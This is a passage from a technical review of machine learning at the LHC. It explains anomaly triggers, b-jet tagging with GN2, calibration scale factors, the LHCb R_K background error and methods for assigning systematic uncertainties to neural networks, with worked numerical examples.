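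Collaborations watch for drift by plotting trigger rates over time. In May 2025, ATLAS found that GELATO's Level-1 rate of 9,500 events a second at a loose threshold roughly matched the prediction, and that it rose and fell with the beam intensity like the rates of established muon and jet triggers. Checking rates is a good test for faults such as a noisy part of the detector. But almost all events that pass are background, so the rate would barely change if the trigger's efficiency for a rare signal fell by half.

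**Automatic thresholds.** Emami and colleagues propose a controller that adjusts the trigger's thresholds on jet energy and anomaly score during a run. At regular intervals, it receives a record of recent trigger decisions and resets the thresholds so that the trigger accepts about 0.25% of background events. It can also estimate how many signal events each setting would keep, using a small library of simulated top quark pairs and Higgs bosons that decay to four bottom quarks. The group tested the controller on simulated events and public CMS data, not in the live trigger.

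A controller of this kind would keep rates stable and save people weeks of manual tuning, but it would make errors harder to see. The efficiency would change every time the threshold did, so analysts would need the full history of thresholds and would have to apply it to their simulated events. Stable rates would also no longer be reassuring. With fixed thresholds, a faulty calorimeter cell that adds energy to many events makes the rate jump, and someone investigates. An automatic controller would raise the threshold until the rate was normal again, and the trigger would then reject more signal events while the rate plot looked fine. The collaboration would have to monitor the thresholds as closely as it now monitors the rates. If the controller also used the simulated library to choose its settings, it would favour signals that resemble top quarks and Higgs bosons, which partly defeats the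 purpose of an anomaly trigger.

### Measuring efficiency on real events

Zero bias data provide the most direct check. They include events that the trigger would have rejected, so physicists can apply the trigger to them and count how many pass. They can also compare the emulator's decision on each event with the chip's. However, these samples are small because CMS and ATLAS can spare only a small part of their bandwidth for random events. If a trigger accepts one crossing in 10,000, a sample of two million contains about 200 accepted events, enough to measure the background rate to about 7%. The sample would contain almost no events that resemble a rare signal.

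The second method uses overlapping triggers. Physicists take events that some other trigger, A, has recorded and count how many of them the trigger under study, B, also accepted:

efficiency of B = (events that pass A and B) / (events that pass A)

If A is a muon trigger that records 10,000 events of a certain kind and 2,000 of them also pass B, the efficiency is 20%, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points. The formula works only if passing A does not make an event more likely to pass B. This condition is hard to meet for AXOL1TL, because its score depends on muons, electrons, photons, jets and missing momentum together. An event with an energetic muon may well score higher than the same event without one, so the measured efficiency would be too high for a signal that contains no muons. The method also gives no direct information about the 740 million unique events, because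 no other Level-1 trigger accepted them.

ATLAS has tried to solve part of this problem by recording extra events for calibration. Addepalli describes three small streams beside the main GELATO one. The first keeps one event a second from those that pass a loose Level-1 threshold, with no second-stage requirement. The second applies a loose version of the second-stage network to events from all Level-1 triggers and keeps four a second. The third requires events to pass both loose thresholds and keeps one a second. ATLAS can use these events to measure, separately for each stage, how the acceptance rises from just below the normal threshold to well above it.

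Known particles offer a third check. When CMS plotted the combined mass of muon pairs in AXOL1TL events, it found clear peaks from the J/ψ and the Z boson. The Z is heavier and rarer, and its peak stood out more than in zero bias data, as expected if the trigger favours unusual events. Physicists could test the calculated efficiency by comparing the number of Z bosons that pass with the number the emulator predicts. But a Z boson that decays to two muons produces two clean, energetic tracks, and a calculation that is right for those could still be wrong for a soft spray of particles such as a SUEP.

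### A false exclusion

Suppose a search expects no background, uses events from an anomaly trigger, and finds nothing. If the new particle would produce s recorded events on average, the probability of recording none is e⁻ˢ. Physicists exclude any value of s for which that probability is below 5%, so the limit is

s = ln 20 ≈ 3 events.

To turn a limit on recorded signal events into a limit on how many of the particles the LHC produced, the team divides by the trigger efficiency, the fraction of signal events the trigger accepts. Suppose the trigger accepts 30% of signal events early in a fill, when many collisions overlap, and 10% late in the fill, and that half the data come from each period. The true efficiency is 20%, but if the team simulates only the early conditions, it will use 30%.

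| | With the simulated efficiency | With the true efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | 20% |
| Limit on particles produced | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of recording none if 12 were produced | 2.7% | 9.1% |

The published limit is 1.5 times too strong. It appears to rule out a theory that predicts 12 particles, although the search would find nothing about once in 11 tries if that theory were true. If the true number were exactly 10, the search would find nothing and wrongly exclude the particle 13.5% of the time, instead of the stated 5%.

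Nothing in the result would alert a reviewer. The collaboration expected no background events and found none, and the trigger rates were normal. Doubling the data would halve both the published limit and the correct one, so the published limit would still be 1.5 times too strong. A stated 10% uncertainty on the efficiency would not help much either, because it would only cover values from 27% to 33%.

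The team could find the error by testing the calculation on real events that resemble the signal, taken from both early and late in the fills. Out of 400 such events, the simulation would predict that 120 pass, with a chance variation of about 9, but only about 80 would pass. This test requires a known process that leaves similar particles in the detector, and there may not be a good one for a signal unlike anything already measured. If someone discovers the mistake after publication, the collaboration can recalculate the efficiency and weaken the limit to 15, but it cannot recover the 80% of signal events that the trigger rejected.

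## Reconstructing and identifying particles

Events that pass the trigger go on to reconstruction, which turns detector signals into particles and jets. Collaborations store the full record of most of these events, so they can repeat the reconstruction if someone finds a mistake. But nearly every analysis in a collaboration uses the same reconstruction software. An error in that software will shift many results together, so agreement among them doesn't show that they are correct.

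### How ATLAS finds b-jets

Quarks and gluons (the particles that bind quarks together) produce jets, which physicists reconstruct by grouping particles that travel in similar directions. A b-jet is a jet that contains a hadron (a particle made of quarks) with a b quark, the second-heaviest kind of quark. Top quarks almost always decay to b quarks, and Higgs bosons decay to b quarks more often than to anything else, so many analyses begin by looking for b-jets.

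A b-hadron lives for about 1.5 trillionths of a second, long enough to travel a few millimetres or even centimetres. The tracks of its decay products therefore lead back to a point some distance from the collision. Hadrons with a c quark also travel a measurable distance, so c-jets are harder than "light" jets to tell from b-jets.

Older ATLAS taggers worked in two stages. Specialised algorithms searched for displaced tracks and decay points, and a neural network combined their outputs. GN2, which the ATLAS Collaboration presents in *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025), replaces both stages with one transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its inputs are up to 40 tracks per jet, with measurements such as how close each track passes to the collision point, and some properties of the jet as a whole. ATLAS fitted its 2.3 million parameters to about 260 million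 simulated jets. The network returns four numbers that add up to one, for b-jets (p_b), c-jets (p_c), jets from tau leptons (p_τ) and light jets (p_u), and ATLAS combines them into a score:

D_b = log [ p_b / (0.2 p_c + 0.05 p_τ + 0.75 p_u) ]

If the outputs are 0.8, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.08, the fraction in brackets is about 9.9. A jet counts as a b-jet if its score exceeds a threshold. The most common threshold keeps 70% of the b-jets in simulated events with a pair of top quarks.

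A classifier's output depends on the mix of classes in its training sample, as Duarte and colleagues explain, so an output of 0.8 from GN2 does not mean that 80% of such jets in real data are b-jets. About 24% of GN2's training jets were b-jets. In a real sample with only 2%, an output of 0.8 would mean a probability of about 20%, assuming that the mix of other jets stayed the same. This difference does no harm as long as physicists use the score only to select jets above a threshold and measure how many pass.

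Physicists describe a tagger's performance by its rejection. If one c-jet in 20 passes as a b-jet, the c-jet rejection is 20. In simulated top-quark events, GN2's c-jet rejection is more than 3 times that of its predecessor, DL1d, and its light-jet rejection is 1.6 times as high. ATLAS measured similar improvements in real collisions, by factors of 3.5 and 1.8.

ATLAS resampled the training jets so that every type had the same distribution of momentum and direction, because the network could otherwise have used those differences as a shortcut. It also trained four copies of GN2, each on three quarters of the data, and tags each simulated jet with the copy that was not trained on it. In addition to identifying jets, the network was trained to predict where each track came from and which tracks share an origin. Without these two extra tasks, rejection falls by up to 30%. The extra outputs also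 let physicists check part of what the network does. For example, the masses of the decay points it finds in simulated b-jets agree well with the true masses, although the network was not trained on mass.

ATLAS is developing a successor, GN3. According to Giacalone, it adds neutral particles and more track measurements, and improves on GN2's rejection in simulated top-quark events by factors of about 1.8 for c-jets and 2.3 for light jets. ATLAS has also studied how performance grows with computing power, and found that the best use of ten times as much computing was about eight times as many training jets and 1.3 times as many parameters. The study started from a tagger with 12 million parameters, trained on 417 million jets. Scaling up to 86 million parameters and 7.7 billion jets improved rejection by factors of up to 1.8 for c-jets and 1.4 for light jets.

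The extra jets all come from simulation. A network trained on 18 times as many jets can pick up finer differences between b-jets and other jets, including some that exist only in the simulation. The real data available to check the network does not grow with the training sample.

### Machine-learned particle flow at CMS

CMS is testing a network for an earlier and more general step called particle flow, which combines tracks with energy deposits to make a single list of the particles in each event. The standard algorithm matches tracks to deposits using hand-written rules, which physicists have to retune whenever the detector changes. The machine-learned version, MLPF, uses a transformer to predict the whole list in one step. Giacalone reports that MLPF takes 0.02 seconds per event on a graphics processor, compared with 0.11 seconds for the standard algorithm on an ordinary processor.

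In simulated top-quark events, MLPF measures the energies of jets with medium momentum up to about 25% more precisely than the standard algorithm. The advantage disappears at the highest momenta. CMS trained and tested the network on simulated collisions, so these figures do not measure its performance on real ones.

An analysis would benefit from the better resolution. If jet energies alone determined the width of a Higgs boson peak, and the background under it were flat, a 25% narrower peak would contain 25% less background and stand out about 15% more clearly. But if the peak in real data were only 10% narrower, a team that fitted the narrower simulated shape over a flat, well-known background would find about 9% too few signal events. The fit would still work, and with few events the difference in shape would be hard to see, so CMS would have to measure the resolution on real jets, such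 as those that recoil against a well-measured Z boson.

### Calibrating a tagger with real collisions

Simulation gets many of a tagger's inputs slightly wrong, and ATLAS considers it impractical to correct each one. It measures the tagger's efficiency in real data instead and corrects the simulation to match. The procedure for b-jets has four steps:

1. **Choose a sample of known composition.** ATLAS selects events with one electron, one muon of opposite charge and two jets. About 90% of them contain a pair of top quarks, so most of the jets are b-jets.
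2. **Measure the efficiency.** ATLAS counts how many jets pass the tagger in each range of momentum. It uses three control regions with more non-b jets to work out how many of those are in the sample.
3. **Form the scale factor.** This is the efficiency in data divided by the efficiency in simulation.
4. **Apply it in the analysis.** Physicists multiply the weight of each tagged simulated jet by the scale factor. If the simulated efficiency is 70% and the scale factor is 0.95, the true efficiency is 66.5%, and each jet that fails the tagger gets a weight of 0.335/0.30, or about 1.12.

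The result depends on the assumed composition of the sample. Suppose that 610 of 1,000 jets pass the tagger, and the team believes that 900 are b-jets. If 5% of the other 100 jets also pass, the b-jet efficiency is 605/900, or 67.2%, and the scale factor is 0.96. If only 880 were b-jets, the efficiency would be 604/880, or 68.6%, and the scale factor 0.98. ATLAS names the modelling of top-quark events as the largest systematic uncertainty in its b-jet and c-jet calibrations.

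Other types of jet require different samples. ATLAS takes c-jets from top-quark events in which a W boson decays to a c quark and an s quark. Light jets are harder because a good tagger rejects nearly all of them, leaving too few to measure directly. ATLAS uses jets produced alongside a Z boson and applies a modified tagger that accepts fewer b-jets and c-jets but almost as many light jets. It measures how often this modified tagger accepts light jets, then extrapolates the result to GN2. This extrapolation is one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

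Small corrections add up when an analysis needs several tagged jets. Suppose the simulated tagging efficiency is 70%, the scale factor is 0.95, and a team forgets to apply it. For 1,000 events with two b-jets each, the simulation predicts that both jets will be tagged in 490 events (0.70² × 1,000). The true number is 442 (0.665² × 1,000), so the prediction is 11% too high. If these events are signal, the team will measure a rate about 10% too low. If they are background, the error can make a signal look weaker. With 100 true background events and 50 signal events, the team would count 150, expect 111, and report an excess of 39 events at 3.7 sigma instead of 50 events at 5 sigma.

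ATLAS found that simulation matches data about as well for GN2 as for DL1d. It also tested how much the efficiency depends on the program that generates the simulated collisions. The table gives GN2's and DL1d's efficiencies at the 70% threshold, divided by their efficiencies in the simulation used for training.

| Alternative simulation | Jet type | DL1d | GN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powheg + Herwig | b | 0.984 | 0.984 |
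| | c | 0.951 | 0.904 |
| | light | 1.003 | 1.000 |
| Sherpa | b | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| | c | 0.923 | 0.938 |
| | light | 1.039 | 1.013 |

ATLAS concludes that GN2 does not depend more on the choice of simulation than its simpler predecessor, DL1d. That is fair overall, although GN2's c-jet efficiency changes by about 10% with Herwig, twice as much as DL1d's. The b-jet efficiency, which matters most, changes by less than 2%. But these numbers only compare simulations, so they would not reveal an error that all the programs share.

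Greif (2026), in *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*, describes an ATLAS tagger for top-quark jets whose scale factor is consistently below 1. One would expect this from a network trained on simulation, because its choices best suit simulated jets. Greif also finds that the gap between data and simulation in light-jet rejection has widened as ATLAS's flavour taggers have improved. This finding may not conflict with ATLAS's comparison, which covers only GN2 and DL1d.

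Arithmetic may explain part of the trend. Suppose the simulation leaves out a detector fault that makes one light jet in 2,000 look like a b-jet. A tagger meant to accept one light jet in 100 would accept 5% more light jets than predicted. A better tagger, meant to accept one in 1,000, would accept 50% more. The fault adds the same number of light jets in both cases, but the better tagger accepts far fewer of the others.

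### When the scale factor does not fit the analysis

A scale factor is an average over the jets in the calibration sample. ATLAS measures it separately for each range of jet momentum, but GN2 uses far more information than momentum. Suppose that the true factor is 0.97 for isolated jets and 0.85 for jets with another jet close by. If five in six calibration jets are isolated, the average is 0.95. A search for a particle whose two b-jets each have another jet close by would need 0.85. If it used the correctly measured average of 0.95, it would overestimate its signal efficiency by a factor of (0.95/0.85)², or 25%, and any limit it set would be too strong by the same factor.

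The problem is worse if GN2 has learned some detail of the simulation that matters only for certain jets. For example, the c-jets in ATLAS's calibration come from W bosons. If the simulation describes them well but describes c-jets from gluons poorly, the measured scale factor will be close to 1, and the estimated background from gluons will be wrong.

An analysis can also use jets with momenta outside the calibrated range. Most jets in top-quark events have a momentum perpendicular to the beam below 250 GeV. In simulated jets above that value, the threshold that normally keeps 70% of b-jets keeps only 30%. A search for a very heavy particle therefore has to rely partly on simulation to extend the calibration. If the simulated efficiency were 30% and the true one 24%, the search would overestimate the expected signal with two b-jets by a factor of 1.56. It could then exclude a particle that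 exists, as in the trigger example.

Physicists can look for such dependence by splitting the calibration sample by other properties, such as the distance to the nearest jet, and checking whether the scale factor changes. They can also measure the scale factor in a second kind of event. Both tests need enough jets in the unusual categories, and the data often contain too few. A team can add an uncertainty for any remaining dependence, but its size is partly a matter of judgement.

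### The R_K measurement at LHCb

Scale factors correct how often real b-jets or electrons pass a selection, but they do not measure how many other particles also pass. LHCb misestimated this contamination in one of the most closely watched measurements in particle physics.

The measurement tests lepton universality, the rule that the forces of the Standard Model (the current theory of particles) act equally on electrons and muons. LHCb counts decays of a B⁺ meson, which contains a b antiquark, into a kaon and either two muons or two electrons:

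R_K = rate(B⁺ → K⁺μ⁺μ⁻) / rate(B⁺ → K⁺e⁺e⁻)

The Standard Model predicts that R_K is very close to 1, with an uncertainty of about 1%. A clear departure would mean new physics. *Updated measurement of R_K at LHCb* (Lancierini, 2021) reported 0.846, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.04 and a systematic uncertainty of about 0.012. This was 3.1 sigma below the prediction.

Electrons are harder to measure than muons because they radiate photons as they cross the detector. To cancel the difference, LHCb divides each count by the number of B⁺ decays to a kaon and a J/ψ particle, which then decays to the same pair of leptons:

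R_K = [N(Kμμ) / N(K J/ψ→μμ)] ÷ [N(Kee) / N(K J/ψ→ee)]

Each N is a count corrected for efficiency. If LHCb overestimates its electron efficiency by 5% in both electron counts, the error cancels in R_K. Earlier experiments have shown that the J/ψ decays equally often to electrons and muons, so LHCb can also use the J/ψ counts to test its efficiency corrections. As a form of blinding, LHCb does not evaluate R_K until the ratio of the two J/ψ counts agrees with 1.

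This test could not detect hadrons misidentified as electrons, which were the actual problem. Some B mesons decay to a kaon and other hadrons, and the detector occasionally identifies a pion or kaon as an electron. The J/ψ decays are so common that a few such mistakes make no noticeable difference to their count, but the Kee decays used to calculate R_K are hundreds of times rarer, so the same mistakes matter. Suppose that there are 1,000 true Kμμ decays and 1,000 true Kee decays, and 50 unrecognised hadron events enter the electron sample. R_K becomes 1,000/1,050, or about 0.95, instead of 1.

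The background was not obvious in the plots either. LHCb identifies B mesons by the combined mass of their decay products. Most of the hadron decays also include a particle that the detector misses, so their masses spread out smoothly instead of forming a separate peak. There are many such decays, most of them poorly measured. When LHCb simulated a selection of them, each contributed too little to matter on its own, but their total was large enough to matter.

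In December 2022 the LHCb Collaboration published a new analysis of the same data in *Measurement of lepton universality parameters in B+→K+ℓ+ℓ− and B0→K*0ℓ+ℓ− decays* (2022). It tightened the electron selection and measured the hadrons that still got through. For this measurement, it built a control region from candidates that failed the strict electron requirements, most of which were hadrons. It used decays of the D* particle, which identify a pion and a kaon without the electron criteria, to determine how often such hadrons would pass. Applying these rates to the control region gave the number of remaining hadron events and the shape of their mass distribution, which LHCb included in the fit.

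| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pions identified as electrons, 2017–18 data | 1.50% | 0.80% |
| Kaons identified as electrons, 2017–18 data | 1.23% | 0.16% |
| R_K | 0.846 | 0.949 |
| Systematic uncertainty on R_K | about 0.012 | 0.022 |

The tighter selection removed about 10% of the electron signal in the data from 2015 onwards. The new R_K is about one standard deviation below the prediction. LHCb's shorter companion paper, *Test of lepton universality in b→sℓ+ℓ− decays* (2022), attributes a shift of 0.064 to the stricter electron criteria, which removed background that had "not been accounted for appropriately", and 0.038 to modelling the remaining background. Together these shifts total 0.102, which is almost exactly the difference between the old and new results and more than eight times the 2021 systematic uncertainty. Because the old and new analyses select somewhat different events,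 chance alone would typically move the result by 0.033.

By a rough calculation, the missing background inflated the electron count by about 12%, enough to lower the ratio from 0.949 to 0.846. More data would have increased the apparent tension with the Standard Model, because the hadron events grow in proportion to the signal.

LHCb checked the correction by changing the electron selection. When it left the hadron background out of the fit and made the selection progressively stricter, the results drifted at first, then levelled off at a value that agreed with the main result. When it included the background, the results showed no trend across two stricter selections, although the strictest should have removed nearly all the hadrons. This is strong evidence that the hadrons caused the earlier deviation. A similar scan can test any analysis that uses a classifier threshold. If the result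 depends on how strict the selection is, the team has either the efficiency or the background wrong.

Going by LHCb's account, machine learning did not cause the error. The 2022 analysis identifies particles with two kinds of variable. DLL compares how well the detector signals fit an electron and a pion, using likelihoods that physicists build for each part of the detector. ProbNN is the output of neural networks trained to recognise each type of particle. LHCb required electrons to pass both, so a learned variable was part of the repair. The analysis also used trained classifiers to reject random combinations of particles and decays with missing particles, and decision trees to correct the simulated B mesons.

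The fault was in the list of backgrounds, and it could have occurred with either hand-written criteria or a network. Even if an electron network let through exactly the measured 1.2% of kaons, R_K could still be wrong if the analysis left those kaons out of the background. In the 2022 paper, misidentified hadrons are the largest systematic uncertainty in the new result, at 2.2% out of a total of 2.3%. Most of that comes from the limited size of the control samples, so it should shrink as LHCb collects more data.

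## Putting an uncertainty on a learned component

LHCb's 2021 uncertainty on R_K was too small because it did not properly account for misidentified hadrons. An uncertainty covers only the effects included in its calculation, and the same is true when physicists assign one to a neural network. Machine learning's own methods of estimating uncertainty can give a small value for a network that is badly wrong, because they do not measure what physicists call a systematic uncertainty.

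### Statistical, systematic and epistemic uncertainty

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, May 2026), the VERaiPHY review of the subject, classifies uncertainties by source and, separately, by whether better knowledge could reduce them.

Statistical uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, while systematic uncertainty persists even with infinite data unless someone corrects the faulty assumption behind it.

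Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data cannot remove, such as the moment at which a radioactive atom decays. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the model, its parameters or the conditions under which it is valid. More data, a better model or better theory can in principle reduce it.

It is tempting to equate "systematic" with "epistemic", but a network trained on too few events has an epistemic uncertainty that is statistical. Haußmann and colleagues divide the epistemic uncertainty of a trained network into four parts:

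| Part | Cause | What reduces it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training variability | Random starting values and the order of the examples lead to different networks | Better training, or averaging several networks | Statistical |
| Data variability | Another training sample would have given another network | More training data | Statistical |
| Model bias | No setting of the network reproduces the true relationship | A more flexible network or better assumptions | Systematic |
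| Domain shift | The training data differ from the data the network is applied to | New data, recalibration or knowledge of the difference | Systematic |

Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich use "epistemic" more narrowly than this, to refer to imperfect training. An "epistemic uncertainty" quoted in a paper may therefore cover only the first row of the table, but for a network trained on simulation the last row is usually the main worry.

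### Why retraining does not reveal a shared fault

The commonest way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to train an ensemble, perhaps ten copies with different random starting values, and take the spread of their answers. The output of copy k for an event x can be written as

f_k(x) = t(x) + b(x) + e_k(x),

where t is the true answer, b is an error that all the copies share, and e_k is the error peculiar to copy k. The shared error cancels in the difference between any two copies, so the spread depends only on the e_k. If ten networks estimate the energy of a 100 GeV jet at 98 GeV, with a spread of 0.3 GeV, the ensemble uncertainty is 0.3 GeV and the error is 2 GeV. A hundred more copies would not help if they all learned from the same simulation.

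*Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) gives an example from a simplified cosmic-ray experiment, in which nine simulated detector stations on the ground record the shower of particles that a cosmic ray sets off in the atmosphere. Kharuk trained networks to estimate the cosmic ray's energy, then applied them to simulated data that stood in for real measurements. In these data, the signal of energetic showers fell off more steeply with distance than in the training simulation. The networks estimated a typical energy of about 1.4 EeV (1 EeV is 10¹⁸ electronvolts), but the true value was about 1.9 EeV. Networks trained from different random starting values still agreed closely, because each had learned the same wrong relation between signal and energy.

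Other methods have a similar weakness. Haußmann and colleagues fitted a simple curve with four of them, including an ensemble and a Bayesian neural network, which gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. They checked coverage, the fraction of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value. All four methods had close to the stated coverage within the range of the training data, but none did beyond it. One of the four, conformal prediction, sets the width of its intervals from the network's errors on a separate calibration sample. It guarantees average coverage for any network, but only if the calibration events and the new events come from the same distribution.

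Duarte and colleagues recommend treating a trained network as a fixed function and leaving the variability of training out of the systematic uncertainty. That suits a tagger whose efficiency a team has measured in real data, but not a network whose output goes directly into the result. The ATLAS measurement of Z bosons produced with jets uses classifiers to reweight simulated events, so Greif includes a separate uncertainty for network initialisation.

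### Passing varied simulations through a frozen network

To estimate a systematic uncertainty, physicists keep the network fixed and change the simulation. They describe each known imperfection by a nuisance parameter, a quantity of no interest in itself whose value they know only approximately. The energy scale of jets is a typical example. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Define the parameters.** The team scales each nuisance parameter θ so that 0 is the best estimate from calibration, and +1 and −1 are one standard deviation away.
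2. **Vary the simulation.** It produces simulated events with each parameter shifted up and down, by simulating again, changing the measured energies or giving the events new weights.
3. **Run the frozen network.** It passes all these events through the network it uses on real data, without retraining.
4. **Build templates.** For each variation, it makes a histogram of the network's output. Interpolating between these histograms, called templates, gives the expected number of events in every bin for any value of θ.
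5. **Fit the data.** It adjusts the signal strength and the nuisance parameters together until the prediction best matches the observed histogram.

The quantity that the team maximises in the last step is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for given values of the parameters:

L(μ, θ) = ∏ᵢ Poisson(nᵢ | μ sᵢ(θ) + bᵢ(θ)) × ∏ⱼ Gauss(aⱼ | θⱼ, 1)

Here μ is the signal strength, nᵢ is the number of events observed in bin i, and sᵢ and bᵢ are the signal and background that the templates predict there. The second product is the constraint term. It represents the calibration measurements aⱼ, which are 0 by convention, and lowers the likelihood when values of θ are far from 0. Moving one parameter from 0 to 2 adds 4 to −2 ln L through this term, so the fit will do so only if better agreement with the data lowers the rest of −2 ln L by more than 4.

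To find the uncertainty on μ, the team "profiles" the nuisance parameters. For each possible μ, it finds the values of θ that fit best and calculates

q(μ) = −2 ln [ L(μ, best θ for that μ) / L(best μ, best θ) ].

With enough events, the values of μ for which q is below 1 form an interval with about 68% coverage. Nuisance parameters widen the interval because different combinations of μ and the nuisance parameters can fit the same data. If a higher jet energy scale would produce the same excess as a signal, either could account for the excess, and μ becomes less certain.

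Pinto, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe another approach, in which physicists take the statistical uncertainty from the curvature of the likelihood, then repeat the measurement with varied models to get the systematic uncertainty. Profiling lets the data correct the nuisance parameters, which makes it more powerful but also more dependent on those parameters being the right ones.

There is some direct evidence that passing varied events through a frozen network can give a reasonable uncertainty. For the ATLAS top-quark tagger that Greif describes, the measured scale factor lay within the calculated uncertainty in every range of jet momentum. The size of the uncertainty depends on the network. ParticleNet, a tagger that works directly on the particles in a jet, had larger uncertainties than a simpler tagger, the Energy Flow Network.

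### When a fit learns too much

Fits often shrink the uncertainty on a nuisance parameter. Suppose a control region contains 10,000 background events, and changing the nuisance parameter θ by one unit changes the background everywhere by 10%. That would change the control region by 1,000 events, while chance variation is only 100, so the fit determines θ to about ±0.1 and the 10% background uncertainty becomes 1%. This is legitimate if θ affects the background in the same way in the control and signal regions.

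A fit over-constrains the background uncertainty when it uses one parameter for both the control region and the signal region, but the prediction is wrong by different amounts in the two. Suppose the team assigned a 10% uncertainty to the predicted background by comparing two simulation programs, and the true background matches the prediction in the control region but is 8% higher in the signal region. If the prediction in the signal region is 2,500 events and there is no signal, the team will see an excess of 200. With the original 10% uncertainty, the excess is 200/√(2,500 + 250²), or 0.8 sigma. After the fit has reduced the uncertainty to 1%, it is 200/√(2,500 + 25²), or 3.6 sigma. The false signal comes entirely from the assumption that one parameter describes both regions, and the control region still agrees perfectly with the fitted model.

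Teams look for this by plotting the fitted value and width of every nuisance parameter. A width far below 1 means that the data constrain the parameter much more tightly than the calibration does, and the team should be able to explain which feature of the data provides that constraint. The team can also split the parameter in two, one for each region, and repeat the fit. In the example, the uncertainty in the signal region would return to 10% and the excess to 0.8 sigma. But splitting every parameter would discard information and weaken the analysis, so physicists have to judge which effects the regions share.

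That judgement is especially hard for theoretical uncertainties. Theorists calculate collision rates as a series of ever smaller terms and stop after a few. The truncated result depends on an energy scale that has no physical meaning, so theorists vary this scale, usually by a factor of two either way, and take the change in the result as an estimate of the missing terms. *Theory Uncertainties in the Extraction of α_s from Drell-Yan* (2025) argues that scale variations cannot handle correlations correctly. They are therefore unreliable for an analysis that uses the shape of a distribution, because its result depends on how errors in neighbouring bins are correlated. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) proposes to give each independent source of theoretical uncertainty its own nuisance parameter, with a true but unknown value. The correlations then follow from which predictions share a parameter.

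### Training with the uncertainty in mind

The standard procedure assigns an uncertainty to the network without changing it. A network trained only on the nominal simulation may rely heavily on a feature that the detector measures poorly, and the resulting uncertainty can cancel the gain in separation. Several methods try to avoid this during training.

The simplest method is data augmentation, which trains the network on a mixture of events simulated with different values of the nuisance parameters, without telling it which value applies to which event. This can make the network less sensitive to variations in those parameters. Duarte and colleagues point out that its output still depends on them, so the team still has to carry out the standard procedure. The method also gives no direct way to choose how much accuracy to give up for stability, and the resulting network can perform much worse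 than one that is given the parameters' values.

**Decorrelation with an adversary.** Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, tried to remove the dependence altogether. According to *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020), theirs was the first proposal to use adversarial networks against systematic uncertainties in particle physics. A quantity is a "pivot" if its distribution is the same for every value of the nuisance parameter z. For a classifier f, this means

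p(f(x) = s | z) = p(f(x) = s | z′) for all s, z and z′.

Louppe and colleagues train the classifier against a second network r, the adversary, which sees only the classifier's score and tries to work out z. The classifier minimises, and the adversary maximises,

E = L_f − λ L_r, with L_r = average of −log r(z | f(x)).

L_f is the usual classification loss, and L_r is small when the adversary predicts z well. The adversary trains for several steps with the classifier fixed, then the classifier takes one step to improve its separation and make z harder to predict from its score. If the score carries no information about z, the best adversary can only reproduce the overall distribution of z.

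The constant λ sets the balance. Louppe and colleagues proved that an ideal solution of this contest is both the best possible classifier and a pivot, provided that such a classifier exists. Often none does, because the feature that separates signal from background also depends on z. In one of their examples, a classifier identified jets from W bosons, and the nuisance parameter was whether pileup was present. Setting λ = 10 made the classifier less accurate but raised the expected significance of the search, because the background was less uncertain.

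The same technique can make a score independent of a measured quantity such as mass, which many searches need for their background estimates. For uncertainties, Duarte and colleagues warn that training usually reduces the dependence but doesn't eliminate it, so physicists still have to propagate what remains.

A team can train a network that takes the nuisance parameter θ as an input, so that it learns a family of functions f(x; θ) instead of a single f(x). This gives the best separation at each value of θ, rather than a compromise across all of them. Duarte and colleagues note that the approach fits naturally into a profile likelihood, where physicists evaluate the model at whatever θ they are testing. However, the team can no longer calculate one score per event and store it, because the score changes every time the fit moves θ. The team also needs enough simulated events to train the network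 across the whole range of the parameters.

**Training on the final uncertainty.** The INFERNO method puts the measurement's expected uncertainty, including the nuisance parameters, into the loss function. CERN's *Systematic uncertainties*, an article in its experimental physics newsletter, reports excellent results on synthetic problems. INFERNO removes the need to choose λ, but the training can optimise only against the nuisance parameters that the team has included in the loss.

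### Decorrelation that shrinks only the estimate

Decorrelation can also make an uncertainty estimate wrong. *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (Ghosh and Nachman, 2021) tested what happens when physicists apply decorrelation to a theoretical uncertainty.

Their first test concerned fragmentation, the process in which quarks and gluons turn into the particles that a detector records. Physicists cannot calculate it from first principles, so simulation programs use approximate models. Pythia uses the string model and Herwig uses the cluster model. Physicists commonly run both programs and take the difference between their results as a one-sigma uncertainty. Often only two such models are available.

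Ghosh and Nachman trained a small network on Pythia events to separate jets of W bosons from ordinary jets, using seven properties such as the jet's mass and measures of whether it has two cores. They then trained a second version on Pythia and Herwig events together, with an adversary trained to identify from the score which program had produced a jet. They set λ to 10 and gave the adversary the true type of each jet so that it could compare the programs separately for W jets and ordinary jets. They kept a third program, Sherpa, out of the training and used it to stand in for nature. Sherpa uses a cluster model, as Herwig does, but implements it differently.

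They compared the programs at the threshold that keeps 10% of W jets, by asking how strongly the network rejected ordinary jets:

| | Ordinary network | Network with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between Pythia and Herwig | about 40% | about 20% |
| Difference between Pythia and Sherpa | large | nearly the same |
| Rejection of ordinary jets | higher | lower |

The estimated uncertainty halved, but the actual difference from the stand-in for nature barely changed. The network had learned to ignore the differences between Pythia and Herwig, which need not be the same as the differences between either simulator and the real world. It had also become a worse classifier.

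As a rough example of how this could affect a search, suppose the simulation predicts 1,000 background events and the true number is 1,400. With a 40% uncertainty on the prediction, the excess is 400/√(1,000 + 400²), or 1.0 sigma. With a 20% uncertainty it is 2.0 sigma, although the prediction is no better.

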